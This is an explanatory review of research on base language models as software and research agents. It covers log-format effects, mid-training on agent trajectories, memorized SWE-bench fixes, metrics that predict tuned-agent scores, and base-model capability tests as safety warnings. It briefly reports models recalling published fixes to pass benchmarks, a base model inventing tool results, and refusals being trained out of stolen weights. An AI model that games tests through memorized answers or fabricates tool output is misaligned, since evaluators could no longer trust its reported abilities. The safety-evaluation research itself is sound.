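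| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |

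Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are similar in size and one generation apart, yet the newer model solved more than four times as many software tasks in one scaffold and almost ten times as many in the other. The scaffold also matters. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by three.

### The same model at 4% and at 33%

The layout of the log made an even bigger difference. Qin and colleagues took 100 of the 500 tasks, ran two models three times on each, and changed only the format:

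| Format of the log | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown for reasoning, XML for commands and outputs | 33.00% | 42.00% |

JSON is a strict notation that programs use to exchange data, and many scaffolds for tuned models expect it. A model writing a command in JSON has to escape every quotation mark and line break, and one mistake can make the whole action unreadable. Such mistakes may explain much of the loss, though the study did not isolate the cause. A tester who used only JSON would have measured about an eighth of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's ability.

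The borrowed steps made a smaller difference. Without them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still solved 24% of the 100 tasks and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%, so adding three steps from a tuned model raised the scores by 9 and 14 points. The steps help partly as a worked example, by showing what the log should look like. But they also come from the task being tested, so a tuned model that opens the right file early has already done some of the work. An opening from a different task would show the format without helping with the task itself. Comparing the two kinds of opening would separate these effects, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Replacing all the openings with new ones from another tuned model changed the scores by at most three points.

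The figures of 24% and 28% are therefore better estimates of what these two models can do alone, though they still depend on a carefully chosen format and on the hints.

### What the tuned versions did differently

Qin and colleagues also ran the tuned versions of the same two models. These used SWE-agent in its original form, with no borrowed steps or special log, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. All the figures are percentages:

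| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted the work explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Left the code unchanged | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

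The base models ran tests in most of their attempts, but they were much worse at acting on the results and tended not to declare the job finished. More of their runs solved the task than ended in a submission, so the grading must have counted some runs that stopped without submitting. A base model that fixes a bug and then keeps working aimlessly until it hits the step limit therefore counts as a success here, though it would be awkward to work with in practice.

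The two base models also failed in different ways. In the 100-task subset, 44% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's patches were correct, compared with 63% of MiMo-V2.5's. MiMo-V2.5 more often produced no patch, sometimes after a long and repetitive search.

The 15-point gap for Qwen is probably too low an estimate of what post-training adds. The tuned model scored 49.4% in this experiment, where it submitted in only about half its runs, but a public score for it on the same benchmark is 69.2%. With the public score, the gap is about 35 points, close to the 36 for MiMo.

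### Why other tests found so much less

NVIDIA researchers published what looks like the opposite result in the same month. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) states that base models' pass@k on SWE-bench Verified stays near zero because the models cannot operate the scaffold. The researchers tested six base models, starting each from the task description alone. Five solved nothing, including three Nemotron base models and the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose tuned version scores 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2% of the tasks.

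That model is the only one in both experiments, and the two teams' results for it are close. NVIDIA's 20.2% is near the 24% that ASAP reported without borrowed steps, especially since the 24% comes from only 100 tasks. "Near zero" is accurate for the other five models in NVIDIA's set-up, but NVIDIA's own table shows that it isn't true of base models in general. The table also reports single attempts, so it doesn't show what many attempts would have produced.

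It is unclear whether the five zeros reflect a lack of skill or a bad fit with the scaffold, because Qin and colleagues tested none of those models. Other experiments in the NVIDIA paper suggest that the fit matters a lot. When the prompt ended with a label announcing a tool call, one base model continued with ordinary prose 48% of the time, and in over half of those cases it invented a tool result or a message from the user. The researchers then wrote the opening characters of the command, so the model started generating partway through an action. On eight software tasks, this raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Asking for a short plan first lowered the share of usable actions from 56% to 38%. Because such small changes can have large effects, a score of zero from one scaffold is poor evidence that a model can't do the work.

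ASAP's 34% or 38% and the 5% that METR (2024) measured for GPT-4-base come from tests too different to show how much base models improved in the two and a half years between them. METR used mostly questions and reasoning problems, which it believed were absent from the model's training data, and it put far less work into its prompt than Qin and colleagues put into ASAP. The JSON result shows that a poor choice of format alone can lower a 2026 model's score to about 4%.

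Newer base models may well be better agents than GPT-4-base. The improvement between two generations of Qwen, measured with one method on the same tasks, is much better evidence of progress than any comparison involving the 5% figure. To find out how far behind GPT-4-base was, someone with access to it would have to run it through ASAP.

### The stage where success nearly tripled

Qin and colleagues also drew evidence from their own base model, which had 30 billion parameters. They saved checkpoints throughout its five stages of training. The first stage was general pretraining. The second used higher-quality text, including instructions and questions with answers, but no records of agents. The third added text resembling agent trajectories and lengthened the training passages from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The last two stages kept using such text and lengthened the passages to 128,000 and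 then 256,000 tokens.

The model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified after the second stage and 27.30% after the third. The last two stages together added only about three points.

The trajectories partly show what changed. During the second stage, the model learned the format of the log. Valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, and the scaffold could read almost every turn. Yet only 36% of the model's runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code. In the third stage, that figure rose to 64%, and the model edited files and ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less. Scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code showed little of this improvement. Over the last third of that stage, their combined score rose by 0.09 points, while success on the agent tasks rose by 4.35.

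Some of the rise could come from the model being able to process its own log, rather than from the agent records, because the longer passages were added at the same time. An agent's log soon exceeds 8,000 tokens, and the team had to extend the second-stage model's context beyond the length it was trained on to run the test.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, come closer to separating the two causes. Working at NVIDIA, they took a base model trained on passages of 8,000 tokens and mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens in passages of up to 256,000. One copy got a mixture with agent records and another got a mixture without them. Both copies, and the original, then went through the same fine-tuning on agent tasks:

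| Mid-training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Long passages, no agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Long passages with agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Long passages of software text alone helped little, and most of the gain appeared only with the agent records. These are single runs, and the researchers warn that differences of a point or two may be noise. The fine-tuning could also have made up for some of what a model lacked beforehand. The experiment supports the view that agent records matter, but it doesn't show how much of the Tencent model's 17-point rise came from them.

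### How many developers do this

Training base models on agent records seems to have quickly become common. In 2025, *APTBench* described a growing trend, and the AgentFounder project used further pretraining to improve search agents. Singhal and colleagues review several later examples. Kimi-Dev's developers mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens of code changes, commit histories and synthetic agent interactions, after which the model needed far less fine-tuning to reach a given level as an agent. daVinci-Dev matched that performance with less than half as many tokens, using trajectory-style data. Qwen3-Coder-Next's recipe includes a stage of trillions of tokens that combines real code changes with agent records.

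The evidence is thinner for GLM-5 and for Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. Singhal and colleagues count both among the models with "agentic" mid-training. They report that GLM-5 was trained on about 160 billion tokens of software-engineering data, built from reported problems and the changes that fixed them, and that Composer 2 was further pretrained on code. Neither description clearly includes step-by-step records.

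NVIDIA's recipe is the best documented. In its longest run, agent records made up 10% of the mixture, or about 50 billion of 500 billion tokens. The collection holds over a million trajectories from more than ten scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. NVIDIA has since expanded the collection to about 90 billion tokens. Its earlier pretraining text contains almost no agent interactions.

Yu and colleagues suspect that familiarity with agent formats explains why Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could work from the task description when five other base models could not. They did not test this, but it fits a side experiment in which Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of their base models on the same 70,000 examples. The two weakest rose from about 7% to about 19%, while the two Qwen3.5 models, which started much higher, gained only about three points. The Qwen3.5 models may have gained less because they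 had already been trained on similar data. However, the fine-tuned models worked without borrowed steps, which could hide some of the improvement.

### Is such a model still "non-agentic"?

A model trained on agent records in mid-training still gets no reward for the results of its own actions. It is therefore still "non-agentic" if the term means only that the developer hasn't used reinforcement learning on it.

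But people who call base models non-agentic usually also picture a model that learned from human writing of every kind, in which a persistent agent is one character among millions. The new records come from tuned models doing tasks, and reinforcement learning may have shaped those models. Developers also select the records. NVIDIA removes unfinished trajectories, malformed tool calls, repetitive loops, and runs in which the agent looked up the solution. Mid-training on selected trajectories is therefore much like the simple form of reinforcement learning described earlier, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts, except that another model made the attempts.

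NVIDIA goes further and excludes tool outputs from the training objective. The model still receives them as input, but only errors in predicting the agent's own turns change its weights. This part of training gives the model practice at acting as the agent, but not at predicting how the computer will respond. After fine-tuning, the model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the outputs excluded from the objective and 27.5% with them included. Developers who want a good agent therefore have a reason to depart from plain text prediction before post-training starts.

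A base model with this history can still write as a poet or a quarrelsome forum user, depending on the prompt. Agent records are a small part of its training text. For alignment researchers, though, it is a doubtful example of a model without an agent's habits. Those who need such a model would do better with a checkpoint from before mid-training, but would still need to check what the pretraining text contained. That checkpoint may be more capable as an agent than its history suggests. The Tencent model could solve 10% of the tasks before it had trained on any trajectories, though with three borrowed steps.

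### Solutions the models may have read

All of these software results depend on a benchmark whose answers are public. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, so anybody who trains a model on public code may also train it on the fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for remembered answers in which GPT-5 questioned three tuned models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one fix, with line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.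 In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced the parameter.

Faulty tests make this worse. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious problems in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions that differ in detail from the original, which favours a model that remembers the original over one that works out its own solution.

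OpenAI tested only tuned models, but those models most likely learned the fixes from public code during pretraining, so base models have probably memorized some of them too. ASAP may be good at prompting models to recall these fixes, because a log that includes a known problem and shows the right file already open is a strong cue for the text of the fix. Qin and colleagues' audit of network use could not detect a solution stored in the model's weights.

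The other benchmarks are somewhat reassuring, since every model also solved at least 12% of Terminal-Bench and 14% of BrowseComp-Plus. But the gain between generations was smaller there. From Qwen3-30B-A3B to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, success rose by a factor of 1.9 on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 4.6 and 9.8 in the two software scaffolds. That pattern could come from remembered fixes or from the extra training on software work that developers have been adding.

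New tasks would help to tell these explanations apart, though good ones are hard to make. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. DeepSWE looks more suitable because its long tasks were written from scratch and its paper was published in July 2026, five months after the Qwen3.5 models came out. After the same fine-tuning, NVIDIA's larger model scored 15.7% on DeepSWE with mid-training and 11.7% without it, so at least some of the benefit of mid-training carries over to problems without a public history. Qin and colleagues did not run their base models on DeepSWE. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell much further below its tuned version, in relative terms, on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, memorization would be a likely reason, though the longer tasks could also widen the gap.

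## Predicting a tuned agent's performance from its base model

Five of the six base models that NVIDIA ran on SWE-bench Verified solved none of the problems, yet their tuned versions score from 38.8% to 80.6%. These zero scores are of little use to a developer choosing one checkpoint for expensive post-training, or to a safety team trying to predict how capable the finished agent will be. Both need a test on which base models can score above zero and whose scores track the tuned agent's performance.

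### When ordinary benchmarks seemed to be enough

In 2024 it looked as if ordinary benchmarks could do this job. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on eight common tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores moved together so closely that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first of these, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. To predict a harder task, they fitted a curve of the form

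log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α,

where E is a model's error rate on that task, S is its list of ability numbers, and β and α come from the fit. Because the curve is S-shaped, an ability that seems to appear suddenly can still be predictable from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues reported that a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, and that programming ability mattered most.

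Programming tests do much worse on recent models. In 2026, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA took ten base models and compared their order on several coding benchmarks with the order of their tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. RepoBench, which asks for the next line of code given other files from the same project, reached 0.830. HumanEval, which asks for short functions, came out at −0.394. With only ten models a figure like that can easily arise by chance, so it is better read as no relationship than as a negative one.

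Part of the trouble is that the base models' scores are close together. On MBPP, another test of short programs, they ranged from 67.2 to 86.0, while the tuned agents ranged from 38.8 to 80.6. But what a test asks for evidently matters too, because RepoBench was the best predictor of the group even though its scores were even closer together, from 73.2 to 82.8. RepoBench involves working across several files, which is closer to an agent's job than writing one function from a description.

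### The step that fixes the bug

Yu and colleagues get round a base model's trouble with scaffolds by letting a stronger agent do most of the task. They take a successful trajectory from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 and replay it in a fresh copy of the software, running the task's tests along the way. They are looking for the decisive step,

T* = min { T in C : V(P≤T) = 1 },

where C is the set of steps that changed the code, P≤T is all the changes made up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass. Suppose the agent edits the code at steps 9, 12 and 15, and the tests fail after step 9 but pass after step 12. Then step 12 is decisive. The base model gets the log up to the end of step 11, and the team measures three things.

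The first is how probable the model finds the stronger agent's action at step 12, in bits per byte:

BPB = −(1 / bytes) Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it).

The sum covers only the agent's words, the name of the tool and the contents of the command. It excludes brackets, labels and other formatting, to which a base model may assign low probability for reasons unrelated to its skill. Dividing the sum by the number of bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable.

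The second is a multiple-choice question. The team shows the model the successful action and three others that failed the tests when applied at the same point, then measures the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. The team repeats the question with the options in four different orders, so that a bias toward the letter A can't raise the score, and may let the model reason for up to 1,000 tokens before answering.

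In the third, the base model takes over and gets up to 32 attempts to finish the task, each at most three actions long. The task counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests, even if the fix differs from the stronger agent's.

### What 0.092 bits per byte means

To check that the measures reflect the base model and not each company's post-training, Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. The table shows the three measurements, made with trajectories from SWE-bench Pro, and the models' later scores on SWE-bench Verified:

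| Base model | Bits per byte | Right choice out of four | Solved within 32 attempts | After identical fine-tuning | Released tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The bits-per-byte figures look close together, but they compound over a whole action. For an action of 200 bytes, a few short lines of code,

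probability = 2^(−200 × BPB).

Qwen's 0.092 gives an exponent of −18.4, so it would write exactly that action about once in 350,000 attempts. Nano's 0.149 gives −29.8, or about once in 900 million. Qwen gives each byte an average probability of about 94% and Nano about 90%, and over 200 bytes that difference compounds to a factor of 2,700.

Both figures understate the chance of fixing the bug, because most fixes can be written in many ways, with other variable names or a different comment, and bits per byte measures the probability of only one of them. Qwen's base model finished 46.9% of the tasks within 32 attempts, which would be nearly impossible if only one text in 350,000 worked.

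A low figure also probably doesn't mean the model can identify the right fix. The team answered the multiple-choice questions by scoring each option separately and picking the one with the fewest bits per byte. On questions from DeepSWE, the ten base models averaged 26.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Shown all four options together, they averaged 41.1%. So when scoring options separately, the base models assigned a strong agent's working fix barely more probability than other agents' failed ones. Since different models wrote the options, differences in style may have masked differences in correctness. Even so, bits per byte seems to measure mostly how familiar a model is with the way strong agents write code, and that familiarity correlates with good results after tuning. Averaging over every step of the trajectory still gave a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with 0.964 for the decisive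 step alone.

A developer could therefore easily inflate the measure by mid-training a base model on records from the same strong agents. This would probably lower the model's bits per byte, whether or not the eventual agent improved by as much.

### Coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) provides the theory behind these tests. Coverage is the probability a pretrained model puts on good responses, and the paper argues that adequate coverage is necessary and sufficient for success in both post-training and picking the best of many samples. Average prediction loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor predictor of coverage.

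Suppose, for example, that one model assigns a 1% probability to the right answer on each of two questions, while another assigns 50% on one question and 0.02% on the other. Both have an average loss of 6.64 bits. But with eight attempts at each question, the first model would solve about 8% of the questions on average and the second about 50%. Post-training that reinforces successes would have far more successes to reinforce in the second model, though almost all of them on one question.

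By this reasoning, the third of NVIDIA's measures is closest to coverage, since it counts everything that works. Bits per byte is an average loss, though on carefully chosen text. Results outside agent tasks also support counting successes. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. They found that checkpoints with higher pass@k on mathematics problems before this training generally had higher pass@k after it. Their larger model showed that the earlier pass@k predicts a model's final performance better than it predicts how much the model improves.

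### How much ten models can show

All three measures put the ten models in nearly the right order. The figures below are rank correlations with the tuned versions' scores, and the first three rows use trajectories from DeepSWE, a benchmark separate from both targets:

| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.964 | 0.833 |
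| Choice among four actions | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Solved within 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| RepoBench | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| MBPP | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.99 for the 0.964 correlation, and from 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench's 0.830. NVIDIA's measures are probably better predictors than RepoBench, but the sample is too small to show by how much. The table also omits model size, the obvious simple predictor to compare them against.

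High correlations are easier to get here than they look, because the tuned scores fall into groups. Four models are well spread out between 38.8% and 60.5%, three lie between 69.2% and 71.3%, and three between 78.0% and 80.6%. A test that ranked the four weakest correctly but reversed the order within each group of three would still have a rank correlation of 0.903. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, differences of a point or two within a group may be noise. The data show that the measures can separate weak base models from strong ones, but not that they can help a developer choose between two similar checkpoints.

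The experiment with identical fine-tuning is the better design because it removes differences between companies' recipes, but it has only three models. A random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six. All three measures ranked the models correctly with trajectories from SWE-bench Pro, but two of them put one pair in the wrong order with trajectories from DeepSWE. The source also matters across the larger group of ten models, where the multiple-choice test's correlation fell to about 0.6 with SWE-bench Pro trajectories.

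The ranking also depends on the task. Kimi K2's tuned version ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, and the measures computed from software trajectories rank its base model fifth or sixth. Yu and colleagues suggest adding trajectories from command-line tasks, which is sensible, but it means a single score for "agent potential" is too simple.

### Bad questions that predict well

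APTBench (Qin et al., 2025) also starts from successful trajectories. Qin and colleagues were similarly dissatisfied with ordinary benchmarks, because six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after tuning.

In some of their questions, the base model is given a log up to a certain step and has to choose the next plan or write the next command. In others, it has to find a bug, pick a working fix or set up a piece of research software. For research tasks, it may have to choose the best report or decide which statements a web page supports. Where several answers might be reasonable, the team made the wrong options worse, for example by having a language model reorder the steps of a good plan or leave some out.

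This takes less work than replaying code and running tests, but it gives less assurance that the marked answer is the only correct one. When NVIDIA's researchers audited 1,682 of the software questions, they judged 727 (43.2%) invalid. One question was clearly flawed because two options had the same wording, "I need to run the script again," but only one counted as correct. The invalid share ranged from 27.2% for questions about choosing a fix to 90.5% for questions about handling errors. These figures may be imprecise because the audit relied on automated review and the auditors were presenting a rival method.

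Yet APTBench predicts well. On the same ten models, scores on its software questions had a rank correlation of 0.879 with tuned SWE-bench Verified scores, slightly above the 0.867 for NVIDIA's own multiple-choice test. The correlation was 0.903 for its research questions, which have nothing to do with fixing software. It was 0.988 for one of the 21 scores the researchers checked, which measures how much a model's short answers to Chinese research questions overlap with the reference answers.

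Scores on summarising Chinese web pages probably predict success at repairing Python because better base models are better at most things, rather than because repairing Python depends on that skill. Nearly any test that is hard and long enough will put the models in roughly the right order. With 21 scores to compare, one is also likely to predict very well by luck. This hardly matters for choosing a checkpoint, but it means that a high correlation is no evidence that a test measures the ability it is named after. Testing whether a base model can find a security hole requires questions with correct answers, even if the broken questions predict the tuned agent's performance well.

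### Predicting without trajectories

RuDE applies the same idea to ordinary written answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, had one model write an answer that met every item on a checklist, then write a worse answer of similar length that broke one to five of the items. A second model checked both. The base model's score is

S = share of pairs with p(good answer | question) > p(worse answer | question).

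The base model's prompt contains two solved examples, followed by both answers, marked A and B. The 28,683 pairs cover medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions and creative writing. When people reviewed 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

On complicated instructions, the base models' RuDE scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the tuned versions' results. Qwen3-4B-Base also scored higher on RuDE than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and it performed better after reinforcement learning. This was a fair test of a prediction made in advance, but an easy one, since anyone who expected the newer generation to be better would have predicted the same result. RuDE has no agent tasks, and a model that can tell a good answer from a flawed one may still be unable to carry out a plan.

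Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do predict agent scores, using only short questions that need no tools. From nearly 60,000 questions in 19 benchmarks, they chose the 100 that best predicted each agent benchmark, then fitted a weighted sum:

predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each x is the model's score on one question. To test the method fairly, they left out one model at a time and predicted its score from the others. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.09 percentage points and the rank correlation 0.67. A small error with a mediocre ranking suggests that the models were close together to begin with.

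All 14 models were released tuned models, so PACE doesn't yet show that a base model's results can predict a tuned agent's performance. It does show that ordinary benchmarks contain some useful questions among many useless ones. But the choice of questions is hard to interpret. For SWE-bench Verified, which involves no pictures, 65 of the 100 selected questions came from tests of visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions best separate the leading models, whereas most of the models can already answer the coding questions. They also warn that the predictions may fail for a new kind of model, because the weights depend on the models used to fit them. A base model would be a new kind of model.

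### Equal scores, different responses to training

All these methods assume that two models that look the same now will respond the same way to the same training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a counterexample. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that was 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material (harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers), then gave all six identical instruction tuning.

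At that point the web copy and the safety copy were within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then put both through the same further training and measured

erosion = refusal rate before − refusal rate after.

Preference tuning lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on a harmless task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, reduced the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both copies learned the arithmetic about equally well, with final scores of 59.4% and 58.7%.

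A capability test before training would therefore have predicted the result correctly here, while a refusal test would have been misleading. The safety text also had to come last. When another copy of the model was trained on it before a stretch of web text instead of after, most of the protection disappeared. Researchers could infer this only from the content and order of the training text, not from the model's behaviour after instruction tuning.

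The effect may be small in full-sized models. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's training data. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens, the difference in erosion shrank from 9.1 points to about half a point. Mid-training can make up well over 1% of a model's training data, as it did for Olmo 3, though developers would normally use safety text for only part of it. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. The researchers compared the copies after instruction tuning, so some test of the base models might have distinguished them.

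If scores before training can mislead, it may help to train every model a little before comparing them. Earlier research on this idea, known as train-before-test, found that models often rank differently on closely related tests, and that fine-tuning each model on the task first makes the rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on that work and gets a similar result without a separate set of training examples, by using reinforcement learning at test time. In one comparison, this made the rankings of models on two sets of mathematics problems much more consistent.

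Benchmarks seem to disagree partly because models differ in how familiar they are with each kind of task. Giving every model the same short round of training removes part of the advantage of familiarity, which should also make comparisons of base models fairer. This training would not have revealed the difference Lu and colleagues found, because their copies still matched after identical instruction tuning.

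### Using a prediction for safety

A ranking of checkpoints is enough for a developer choosing between them, but a safety team has to know whether the finished agent will be able to do something dangerous. A ranking shows only relative ability, so even the lowest-ranked model may be dangerous if all the models are strong.

A straight-line fit could convert bits per byte into a predicted SWE-bench score. With NVIDIA's ten models, the 95% range for an eleventh model of average ability would extend about nine percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish an agent that scores 40% from one that scores 70%. But the prediction assumes post-training similar to that of the other models, and the same base model can produce quite different agents. In the experiment with identical fine-tuning, all three models scored 7 to 10 points below their released versions. The fit is also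 least reliable for models better than the best of the ten, as a leading developer's next model would be. Evaluators would still have to translate the SWE-bench score into a level of danger.

A safety team that needs to know an agent's level of performance would often do better to fine-tune the checkpoint briefly and test the resulting agent. This takes far more work than reading off probabilities, but it produces a score on a real task, or on the dangerous task itself.

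Technical failures also matter more here. When NVIDIA's researchers overloaded a server, some attempts returned nothing and the grading program counted them as failures. One model scored zero, then 34.7% when they reran it properly. Such a mistake might lead a developer to discard a good checkpoint or a safety team to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

The most basic limit of NVIDIA's method is that it starts from a successful trajectory, so if no agent has completed a task, there is nothing to replay and no decisive step to find. The method can help estimate whether a new base model will match existing agents, but not whether it will gain an ability that no model yet has. That estimate is useful to a company some way behind the leaders or to anyone assessing an open-weight base model.

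Records of human work could fill part of that gap. APTBench already takes some of its questions from setup instructions that people wrote, and an expert's log of a real intrusion could supply both the opening and the decisive action. The team would still need an automatic test of success, which capture-the-flag exercises have but most laboratory work in biology lacks. Even with one, a base model's success from the expert's last step does not show that it could have reached that step alone, because the expert has already chosen the target, found the flaw and ruled out approaches that fail.

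## What a base-model test can and cannot warn of

A safety team may only need a warning that somebody could put the model to a dangerous use, not an exact prediction of how capable an agent will be. In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter briefly suggested that base models could serve as this kind of "fire alarm".

A base model continues whatever text it gets, so it has no settled wish to cause harm. If testers start a log of a break-in and the model writes commands that work, they have shown that the skill is in the weights and that a person with bad intentions could use it. This is true even if the model would never attack anyone unprompted. The finished assistant's refusals offer little protection, because someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. The test would also warn the developer before anyone had built an agent.

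### Why a failure counts for less than a success

This reasoning covers only the case where the alarm goes off. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. How far a failure should reassure them depends on how reliably the test brings out an ability that is there:

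chance of the ability after a failure = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p),

where p is the testers' estimate beforehand and s is the chance that a model with the ability passes. (The formula assumes that a model without the ability always fails.) Suppose p is 50%. If s is 95%, a failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. If s is 30%, it lowers the estimate only to 41%, and the testers have learned very little.

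For a base model on an agent task, s may well be low. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored between 4% and 33% on the same software tasks, depending on the format of a work log.

Successes need checking too, because the model may have guessed, remembered a published solution or got too much help from the steps in the prompt. Testers can look for these problems in the successful attempts, which is much easier than looking for a better prompt that nobody has thought of.

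### An alarm set at 20%

Suppose a company had decided in 2023 to start full safety testing of any model that could complete 20% of METR's agent tasks. GPT-4-base scored 5%, so it would not have triggered the testing, even though the tuned version scored 30% in the same scaffold. METR's remedy is to add a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level that worries evaluators, to allow for later improvements.

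In this case the margin would have had to be very large. Post-training added 25 percentage points, and subtracting 25 points from 20% would put the alarm level below zero. Post-training also raised the score sixfold, and dividing 20% by six gives an alarm level of 3.3%. GPT-4-base would have exceeded that level, but only just, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 7%. The tuned model scored 38% in METR's most elaborate scaffold, and allowing for that would lower the alarm level to 2.6%.

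The company could have worked this out only in hindsight, because the margin can't be calculated without the tuned model's score. To use the margin as a warning, the company would have to measure it on one model and apply it to the next.

### Eight days of reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a good test of whether margins carry over, because it made two models from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It released the first, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the second, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning without any instruction tuning first.

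The model was trained on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were between the required tags. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million in all. Nobody showed it how to reason, yet its solutions grew longer and it began to go back and check its work.

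The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised that to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to about 90%.

All of this happened without any change to pretraining. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, so the reinforcement learning added less than 4% to that.

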